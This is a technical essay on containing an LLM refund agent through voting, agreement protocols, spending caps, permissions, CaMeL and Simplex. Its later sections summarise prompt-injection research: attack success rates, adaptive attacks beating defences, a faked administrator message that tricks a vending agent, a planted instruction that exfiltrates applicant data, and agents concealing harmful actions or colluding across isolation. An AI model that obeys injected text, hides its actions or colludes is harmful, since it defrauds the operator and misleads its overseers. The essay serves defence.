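Let k be the largest number of replicas that may fail on one request. If the replicas are fail-silent, k + 1 are enough. At least one still answers, and any answer that arrives is right.

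If up to k replicas can return wrong values, a trusted voter needs 2k + 1 replicas in total. At least k + 1 answers are then right, and they form a majority even if all the wrong ones match. With only 2k replicas, k identical wrong answers could tie with k right ones. The refund agent's voter can be a few lines of thoroughly tested code in front of the payment service.

Sometimes there is no voter that everyone trusts. Suppose a shop, a courier and a manufacturer each run an agent, and the agents must agree, by exchanging messages, on whether to refund a customer for a broken vase. A faulty agent can send conflicting messages to the other two. Tolerating k such agents requires at least 3k + 1 agents in total.

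| How replicas fail and who decides | Replicas needed | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-silent; any answer counts | k + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong values; a trusted voter compares them | 2k + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Different messages to different replicas; no trusted voter | 3k + 1 | 4 | 7 |

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one traitor

The shop's agent announces "refund" or "refuse" to the other two, which then report to each other what they heard. Theorists call an agent honest if it follows the protocol. All honest agents must reach the same decision, and if the shop's agent is honest, they must adopt the decision it announced. Consider three cases:

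1. The shop's agent is honest and announces "refund". The manufacturer's agent is faulty and reports that it heard "refuse". The courier's agent must decide "refund".
2. The shop's agent is honest and announces "refuse". The courier's agent is faulty and reports that it heard "refund". The manufacturer's agent must decide "refuse".
3. The shop's agent is faulty. It announces "refund" to the courier's agent and "refuse" to the manufacturer's. Both honestly report what they heard.

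In case 3, the courier's agent has received the same messages as in case 1, so it decides "refund". The manufacturer's agent has received the same messages as in case 2, so it decides "refuse". The two honest agents disagree. Further rounds don't help, because a faulty agent can keep sending whatever an honest one would have sent in the other case. Larger groups have the same problem when a third of their agents are faulty. If 3k agents could tolerate k faulty ones, three computers could each run a third of the agents and tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible.

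Adding the payment provider's agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers now takes the majority of the shop's message and the other two receivers' reports. If one receiver is faulty, each of the other two still has the shop's true message and one true report. If the shop's agent is faulty, all three receivers work correctly and compare the same three messages, so they reach the same decision.

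### What deadlines and signatures change

Digital signatures prevent an agent from misquoting another, so the manufacturer's agent can't invent a "refuse" that the shop's agent never signed. If the shop's agent signs two contradictory announcements, the other two agents discover the contradiction when they compare what they received. Three agents can then tolerate one traitor, and GUARDS relies on this when it runs with three units.

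This works only if messages arrive by a known deadline. Without one, an agent can't tell a silent participant from a slow one, so it can wait for only n − k of the n answers. The k missing answers may be from honest but slow agents, and k of those that arrived may be from traitors. The honest answers outnumber the traitors' only if n − 2k > k, so the group needs 3k + 1 members even with signatures. Fail-silent replicas depend on the deadline too. If two of them lose contact and each concludes that the other has stopped, both may pay the customer.

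Agents can agree and still be wrong. If every honest agent misreads the refund policy in the same way, even a perfect protocol will make them agree on the wrong refund.

### Comparing answers written in words

Computers that run the same program on the same input usually produce identical bits, so a voter can compare the outputs directly. With three language-model replicas, all the outputs may be right even though no two match. For example, they might return "refund $18", "issue a refund of 18.00 USD" and "the customer should get her money back".

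The shop can avoid this with a canonical form, a fixed format in which equal answers look the same. Each replica fills in the order number, the decision, the amount in cents and a reason from a list. The voter compares these fields and ignores any explanation, and the shop uses a template for the message to the customer. For amounts, the voter can also take the median, which is correct whenever most replicas return the correct amount.

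The voter also needs a rule for cases with no majority. The product-search system in *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) accepts a label if two of its three models agree. If all three differ, it picks the label with the highest average confidence. This is reasonable for search results, but a clerk should settle split votes about money.

Some answers, such as a summary of a long complaint, don't fit a form. The shop could have another model judge which summaries mean the same thing, but this judge would be a new single point of failure. With three independent replicas that each fail on 5% of requests, the vote fails on about 0.7% of requests. A judge that groups answers wrongly on 2% of requests would add nearly three times as many failures. The judge also reads whatever the replicas quote from the customer's message, including any planted instructions.

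A judge may favour answers like its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark other models' answers without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Grouping answers by meaning is easier than marking them, but the judge can still treat a familiar mistake as equivalent to the right answer.

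### Letting the models negotiate

Some developers leave agreement to the models, which exchange messages until they settle on an answer. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a simple game. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer any number. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a reason, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents reach valid agreement if all the honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

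| Games without a faulty agent | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning that traitors may be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The warning lowered the success rate and roughly doubled the time to agreement, although there were no traitors. Larger groups also agreed less often.

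The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and instructed the faulty ones to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most games failed because time ran out before the agents agreed, and the agents rarely settled on an invalid result. In the shop, a stalled discussion would produce no result, which a clerk can handle.

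The evidence covers only two small models from one family, so larger models may do better. Berdoz and colleagues report 600 games without faulty agents, but their 25 games per configuration add up to 300. They tested only one hostile strategy and did not let faulty agents send different messages to different recipients, which is the behaviour that makes the classical problem hard.

Ordinary code does much better at this task. If every program announces its number once and all of them adopt the smallest, they always agree after one round. If a minority of programs are faulty but each sends the same number to everyone, the correct programs all receive the same list, and adopting its median keeps the result within the range of the correct programs' numbers. No rule could guarantee that a correct program started with the chosen number, because nobody can tell a faulty program's first proposal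 from a correct program's. The models should therefore only produce the answers, and code should run the agreement protocol.

### Weighting and filtering the answers

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system that works this way. Worker models write answers, and evaluator models score each one on five criteria. Code broadcasts the signed messages so that every recipient gets the same version. The code then combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores have little effect on this point. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

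The design needs signatures, a known limit on message delay and an honest majority in each group. Jo and Park tested it on one question with eight honest evaluators and up to seven faulty ones. The faulty evaluators gave the faulty worker full marks and everyone else zero. A correct answer won with up to six faulty evaluators, but the faulty answer won with seven, even though most evaluators were still honest.

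The faulty worker's answers were easy to spot in this test because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. The evaluators had more trouble with ordinary mistakes. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while one right answer received only 55.6. Jo and Park name unreliable scoring as a problem for future work. The consensus stage also took about 221 seconds, too long for a shop with a one-minute timeout.

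*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims far greater tolerance. Its method, CP-WBFT, reached the right decision with six faulty agents out of seven, or 85.7%, whereas classical theory allows fewer than a third. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The method then picks the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. In one version the models state their own confidence, and in the other a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations.

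The claim doesn't contradict the theory, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In the first version, GPT-4o-mini was the honest agent and the faulty ones were six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the protocol and didn't fake their confidence. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions in each task so that strong models would do well on them and weak ones badly. Even so, 70% of all first answers in one mathematics test were right, so the six "faulty" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time.

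When the agents stated their own confidence and could all communicate directly, CP-WBFT decided correctly on 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the safety questions. The version that read activations scored 100% on both, but that version needs access to every agent's internals, which an attacker would not grant. There are theoretical limits on what agents can achieve when faulty ones may do anything. CP-WBFT relies on extra evidence about which answer is right, so it is more like an abstention threshold than a vote.

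*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* reports a test of CP-WBFT in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that sent a weak model's answers with a faked confidence of 1.0. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 62% of the agents' first answers were right. After the agents ran CP-WBFT with all of them connected, the majority was wrong on every problem.

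The paper's method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores stated confidence. Each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives and discards up to three that score below its own answer, starting with the lowest. It then revises its answer. The majority was right on 77% of the same problems, but seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds. An overconfident agent can also discard right answers and keep its own wrong one.

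In another test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that each solved every problem when working alone faced three adversaries. The majority of the honest agents was right on 10% of problems after CP-WBFT and on 93% after Self-Anchored Consensus. A trusted voter that counted the seven first answers would have scored 100%, because the four right answers would outnumber the other three. Self-Anchored Consensus is for networks without such a voter. The shop has one, so using Self-Anchored Consensus would cost it more and make its answers worse.

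### Replicas that make the same mistake

All the replica counts assume that no more than k replicas fail on the same request. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In the original, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without contact with one another. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to common readings of an unclear specification, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

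Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a first screening. At least two of these 48 programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake of computing the circle through three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

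Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average single program to 131 for the average group of three deciding by majority. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting helps less if a team already avoids bad programs. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

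Language models that answer questions also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure.

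In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not pick out the correct answer when more models chose a wrong one.

Correlated errors reduce the value of each extra vote. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N votes with an average error correlation of ρ are worth about

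N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of models. If one shared, normally distributed factor drives the errors, this floor is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where e is the error rate of a single model, ρ is how strongly the factor ties the models together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that each fail on 5% of requests, the floor is about 0.1% at ρ = 0.3 and 1.7% at ρ = 0.6.

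### Which kinds of diversity help

Combining repeated runs of one model averages out random errors, but the model's average answer may still be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 15 small models estimated quantities. Repeated runs of one model scattered almost independently around that model's average answer to each question. These averages were often wrong in the same direction across models, with error correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 on the more robust measures.

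Varying the prompt to diversify a single model's answers did not improve the vote in *Model Capability Dominates*. The paper tested this on competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases.

Changing the programming language or coding tool also did little to prevent shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Some of the recurring faults came from ambiguities in the specification. If the shop's policy doesn't say whether "14 days" runs from purchase or delivery, several different models may all use the wrong start date, and rewriting the sentence will help more than adding another model.

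Models from different companies are a better choice, but the gain may be small. In Kim and colleagues' larger comparison, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. Both effects are modest compared with the 42% average. The study of small models found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

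If a team uses several models from one family, it can give the family a single vote, as *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends for models that interpret images. Five models with an error correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent votes, but they would outvote three unrelated models if each model had one vote. The method works if models from different families have less in common than models from the same family, and each family is right more often than not.

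Models that work in different ways can complement each other better. The product-search system combines language models that generate text with a smaller model built only to classify it. One pair of models disagreed on 14.2% of test cases, and on 26.8% in the most abstract task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in mixed committees were weakly enough correlated for voting to work in practice. Correlation therefore varies with the task, so the shop has to measure it on its own requests. It can run each candidate model on the same few hundred old cases and count how often two of them propose the same wrong refund.

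For the refund agent, the most useful way to vary the replicas may be to give them different information. One could read the customer's message while another receives only the photo and the courier's delivery report, so a misleading message can't affect both.

Replicas also lose their independence if they can communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined a single attack. The shop should give its replicas no shared memory, files or message channels, and should test that separation.

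### Voting on one small step at a time

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, completed it without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model.

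MAKER gives every move to a fresh model call. The call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats each call until one answer is d votes ahead of every other. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format. Answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, so the system needs no judge.

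Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same answer, which is the worst case. The probability that the right answer wins the vote is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

For a task with s steps, raising this to the power s gives the chance of a perfect run. At p = 0.999, close to the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short responses, a run of a million steps without voting would almost certainly fail. A lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of success, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. To succeed with probability t, the system needs a lead of at least

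d = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up to a whole number. For t = 0.95, the result is three, the lead they used.

On average, each vote increases the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so reaching a lead of d takes about d / (2p − 1) votes. If c is the price of a call and v the share of responses that pass the length and format checks, the total cost is about

c × s × d / (v(2p − 1)).

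The puzzle takes a little over three million calls if nearly all responses pass. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a slightly larger lead at each step.

This result depends on small steps. If one call handles m steps, two responses match only if they agree on all of them, and the cost grows by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1). At p = 0.95, giving each call 100 steps instead of one would make the task about 160 times as expensive. For the shop, this favours voting separately on the order number, the reason for the return and the amount over voting once on everything the agent did.

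The formula holds only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one on every step. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a step most of the time, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. Such steps were rare in the puzzle. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Long or badly formatted responses were more likely to be wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

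The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt contains the strategy, so every step has one correct answer that follows from simple rules, and most errors are slips. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. The shop should likewise use code wherever it can write down the rule, and use voting only for small tasks that require reading.

One such task is finding the order number in a customer's message. Suppose the model gets it right 98% of the time. With one call per request, it would return 200 wrong numbers over 10,000 requests. If the errors are random, requiring a lead of two votes would reduce this to about four, with an average of 2.1 calls per request. But if half of the 200 errors come from messages that the model misreads every time, about 100 wrong numbers would remain no matter how many votes the shop takes. Many of these messages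 may mention two orders, in which case comparing the items the customer describes with each order's contents would help more than another vote.

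## Limiting what any output can do

To contain an agent, the engineer assumes that it will send the worst possible message on every channel it can write to, and limits what that message can do. Containment doesn't require wrong outputs to be detectable, as a checker does, or to be in the minority, as a vote does.

For the refund agent, this work starts with a list of its output channels.

| Output channel | Worst message | Consequence without limits | Possible limit |
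|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | A thousand refunds of $500 to an attacker's account | The shop loses $500,000 | Refunds go only to the original card, up to the price paid, under a total cap |
| Order database | A command that deletes or changes orders | The shop loses its records | Read access to one customer's orders |
| Message to the customer | A link to a fake login page, or another customer's address | Fraud or a privacy breach | Templates that code fills in from the records |
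| Case record | "A clerk has approved this refund" | Nobody investigates a wrong payment | The payment service keeps its own log |
| Note to a clerk | A false but convincing reason to approve | The clerk approves a fraud | The clerk sees the order and delivery records first |

Requests for information belong on the list too. If the agent can open web pages, an attacker can get it to open an address on the attacker's server that contains a customer's phone number, and the server will record the number.

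### Permissions and bounded actions

Giving the agent a clerk's login is the quickest way to connect it, but that login probably opens every order in the shop. The shop can instead limit the agent's permission to one request. When a logged-in customer asks for a refund, the shop's software can open a session in which the agent can read only that customer's orders. The agent then can't refund a stranger's order, even if a message leads it to try. *CARI* (2026) lists software for setting such limits, including Progent, which lets developers program an agent's privileges for each tool, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in isolation.

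The form of a command also limits what the agent can do with it. A general payment command has fields for an amount and an account number, and the agent can put anything in them. The shop can instead offer a command that takes only an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code then looks up the price and refunds the card the customer used. The worst result of a single command is then a full refund that the customer doesn't deserve. Each refund is now fail-bounded, but an attacker can still repeat it on many orders.

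### Caps, and the honest refunds they delay

Suppose the agent still has the general payment command, with a limit of $500 per refund but no limit on the number of refunds. If it issues 1,000 refunds of $500 in an hour, the shop loses $500,000. A cap of $2,000 an hour would limit it to four such refunds and reduce the loss by 99.6%.

The cap belongs in the payment service, where the agent can't change it, and it should apply to any 60-minute period. If the count restarts on the hour, an attacker can take $2,000 at 10:59 and another $2,000 at 11:00. The service also has to reserve money before paying it out. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous requests for the same last $400.

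An hourly cap holds back some honest refunds in the busiest hours. Suppose all 10,000 monthly requests are honest and worth $40 each. They arrive at 70 an hour during 20 hours of sales, 30 an hour during 150 other busy hours, and about 7 an hour the rest of the time. A cap of $2,000 an hour allows 50 refunds, so it holds back 20 in each sale hour, or 400 a month. Clerks can handle those 400 at $6 each.

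| Hourly cap | Largest loss in one hour | Honest refunds held back per month | Cost of clerks per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,650 | $9,900 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 400 | $2,400 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | 0 | $0 |
| None | $500,000 | 0 | $0 |

Raising the cap from $2,000 to $3,000 saves $2,400 a month but adds $1,000 to the most the shop can lose in an hour. That is worthwhile if somebody will notice an attack within an hour or two, but not if an attack could run all weekend. Real refunds also vary more than in this example, and a single refund for a $2,500 laptop would exceed the $2,000 cap. The shop can replay last year's payments to see which ones each cap would have held back.

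With a cap of $2,000 an hour, a patient attacker can still take $48,000 a day. Adding a cap of $20,000 a day would cut this by more than half. If the sale hours are spread over five days, the agent would pay out about $18,500 on a sale day, so the daily cap would not hold back any more honest refunds.

An attacker can also use up the cap on purpose, so that every honest customer has to wait for a clerk. A per-customer limit, such as $500 a week, prevents a single account from doing this.

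### Delay, reversal and approval

The shop can hold each refund for a day before paying it. Suppose an attack starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and the shop discovers it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. With only the hourly cap, the attacker has taken up to $126,000. With a 24-hour hold, the shop can cancel the last day's refunds, and the loss is at most $78,000. Adding the daily cap reduces the maximum loss to $40,000. If a clerk reviewed the held refunds every day and recognised the attack, the shop could cancel all of them.

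Holding refunds makes honest customers wait a day for their money, so the shop might hold only refunds above $100. Store credit is another option, since the shop can cancel it until the customer spends it. Some effects have no remedy, such as revealing someone's address in a message, and the shop needs to limit those in advance.

A clerk can approve any requests that remain after these measures, such as refunds above $200 or anything beyond a cap. Approval is too expensive to be the main protection. At $6 each, approving all 10,000 requests would cost $60,000 a month, more than the $22,500 the bare agent costs, including all its mistakes.

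### How prompt injection turns a working agent into an adversary

With prompt injection, an outsider can deliberately produce the worst message by planting text in a message, review or web page, without breaking into any of the shop's computers. This strengthens the case for tight limits, which might not be worthwhile if only accidents could produce that message. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for agents that use tools.

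In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents based on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for agents that call tools, the kind closest to the refund agent. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition continues, with rounds up to August 2026 and scenarios that include unintended payments.

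For most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply, but the shop loses money whether or not the action is concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1–3%. Real attackers may succeed less often than the participants, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

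A low success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that an attacker needs only one attack to work. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39.

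At 4.8% per attempt, it is more than 99%.

### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

A *static* test runs a fixed list of attacks, while an *adaptive* attacker revises the wording of an attack after seeing how the defended system responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

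Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's own. Repeating the user's task does not help here, because the injected steps appear to be part of it.

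Later defences have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that stopped most static attacks, although the adaptive attacks were tested on cases chosen for being vulnerable.

The models themselves have become harder to attack. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded human attack from the 2025 competition. New attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same kind of scenario succeeded less than 4% of the time. On several harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though grading errors account for some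 of the failures.

According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two earlier attack programs found no successful attack on leading models. This is weak evidence of safety, because a program that never succeeds gets no signal about how to improve. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports the same problem with one of these programs and therefore makes no claim about adaptive attacks.

GPT-5.5 had very different results on the two kinds of test. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran it on 949 tasks with fixed injections, and none of the injections succeeded. But GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. A perfect score on a fixed list is therefore no reason for the shop to raise its caps.

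### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Injection works because the model that reads the customer's text also chooses the next action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives these jobs to two separate models. It works as follows:

1. A *privileged model* reads the trusted instruction and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the whole task and never sees what the tools return.
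2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a category.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from untrusted text stays untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy in ordinary code inspects the labels and allows or rejects the call.

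One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules would suit the shop. It forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

In the refund agent, the trusted instruction has to come from the shop because the customer's message is untrusted. The program would fetch the order, have the quarantined model extract the item and the reason from the message, apply the refund policy in code, and pay the recorded price. A message that demands $500 for another account might corrupt the quarantined model's output, but the program contains no step that pays another account. Since most refunds take the same few steps, engineers could write the program themselves and leave out the privileged model.

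Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and usefulness on industrial maintenance tasks. They tested systems in which a lead agent delegates work to other agents, first with CaMeL in each agent and then with their own extension, multi-CaMeL. They set no policies for step 5, so the results reflect the separation alone.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
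|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, average of five models | Baseline | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Tasks completed, average of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Baseline | −13.4 points | −14.3 points |

The average attack rate comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two strongest models, CaMeL removed few or no successful attacks and lowered usefulness by about 13 points. The reason to use it with them is that the separation prevents injected text from adding new actions, however the attacker words it. A test with fixed attacks can't show this for an ordinary agent.

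Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. Suppose the order record shows that the customer paid half with a gift card. An ordinary agent could look up the card, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the privileged model planned for this case. In other failures, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used.

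The extension was necessary because CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically carry over from one agent to the next. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The lead agent's program put a summary of the database into its message to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as trusted, including the planted instruction, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

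*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also describes a gap in the labels. Suppose a program sets "eligible" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the customer's message mentions damage. If the message doesn't mention damage, "eligible" stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the message determined its value. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, so it has the same gap.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

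CaMeL deals with instructions hidden in text. Many vehicle and aircraft engineers use the *Simplex architecture* to protect against a complex controller that may go wrong for any reason. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that decides which is in charge.

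The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose a learned system drives a car at 20 metres per second. The monitor needs half a second to take over, and the brakes then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car travels 10 metres before braking starts and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is 50 metres away, whatever the learned system is about to do. Safety depends on the brakes, the monitor and its sensors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to verify the controller.

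The shop already has a candidate for the safe controller, the small program that refunds an order only if the warehouse has scanned the parcel. A payment can't slow down like a car, so the monitor has to decide before each one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure, where a gate has to judge each change before it happens. The shop's monitor could let the agent act as long as

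amount paid + amount reserved + proposed refund ≤ cap.

With $1,900 paid in the past hour and $60 reserved, a $50 refund would bring the total to $2,010. The monitor would then hand control to the simple program, which needs its own budget so that it doesn't stop when the agent does.

With a cautious monitor, the system loses much of the complex controller's benefit. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of monitors as a major bottleneck. Its design lets the monitor use the learned component's output, which such systems normally forbid, and the paper derives conditions under which this remains safe. A conservative version for the shop would let the agent trigger a switch by reporting a suspicious message, but would never let the agent's report prevent a switch.

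### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker can do damage without exceeding any limit. An agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine at OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and chatting with customers. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red practise on a simulation before it attacked the real agent. GPT-Red faked a sign that its message came from a trusted administrator, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

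The price limit stopped the agent from setting a price below $0.50, but that minimum was far too low for expensive goods. A minimum based on each item's cost would have limited the loss, and a login check on cancellations would have protected the other customer.

Separating text from decisions doesn't solve this either. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, then placed fake cookie notices in advertisements. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers call this *branch steering* because the attacker chooses among paths the program already allows. A customer who falsely claims that a vase arrived broken steers the refund program in the same way.

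### Persuading the person who approves

If the clerk reads the agent's summary of a case, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Claude Opus 4.5's final reply met the judges' criteria, including concealment, in about a quarter of the cases where it had carried out the harmful action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in about half. The agents' tool logs contained the evidence, but the researchers consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

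The shop should therefore build the approval screen from its own records. Code can display the exact payment, the delivery scan, the photo and the customer's earlier refunds, with the agent's text below them, labelled as unverified. A photo can still be fake, so the caps should also apply to refunds a clerk has approved.

### Small steps that add up

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, authorised actions can together cause harm even when no single action is harmful. Suppose someone with 200 customer accounts obtains one undeserved $40 refund per account each week. That totals $8,000 a week but averages only about $48 an hour, so neither the hourly cap nor the limit per customer stops it.

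CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it runs, so it can enforce a rule such as "approval must come before payment". It would still miss this fraud if each refund request runs as a separate program. The shop needs totals across requests by payment card, delivery address and product, and a monthly comparison of refunds with returned goods.

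An attack can also unfold over time. The survey describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The refund agent can avoid this by starting every request with an empty memory and reading the customer's history from the order database.

### Tasks that need broad permissions

The refund agent is easy to contain because it needs only a few actions. An agent that operates a computer mostly clicks and types. The same click may close a window or send a payment depending on what is on the screen, so a policy can't block harmful clicks based on their coordinates alone.

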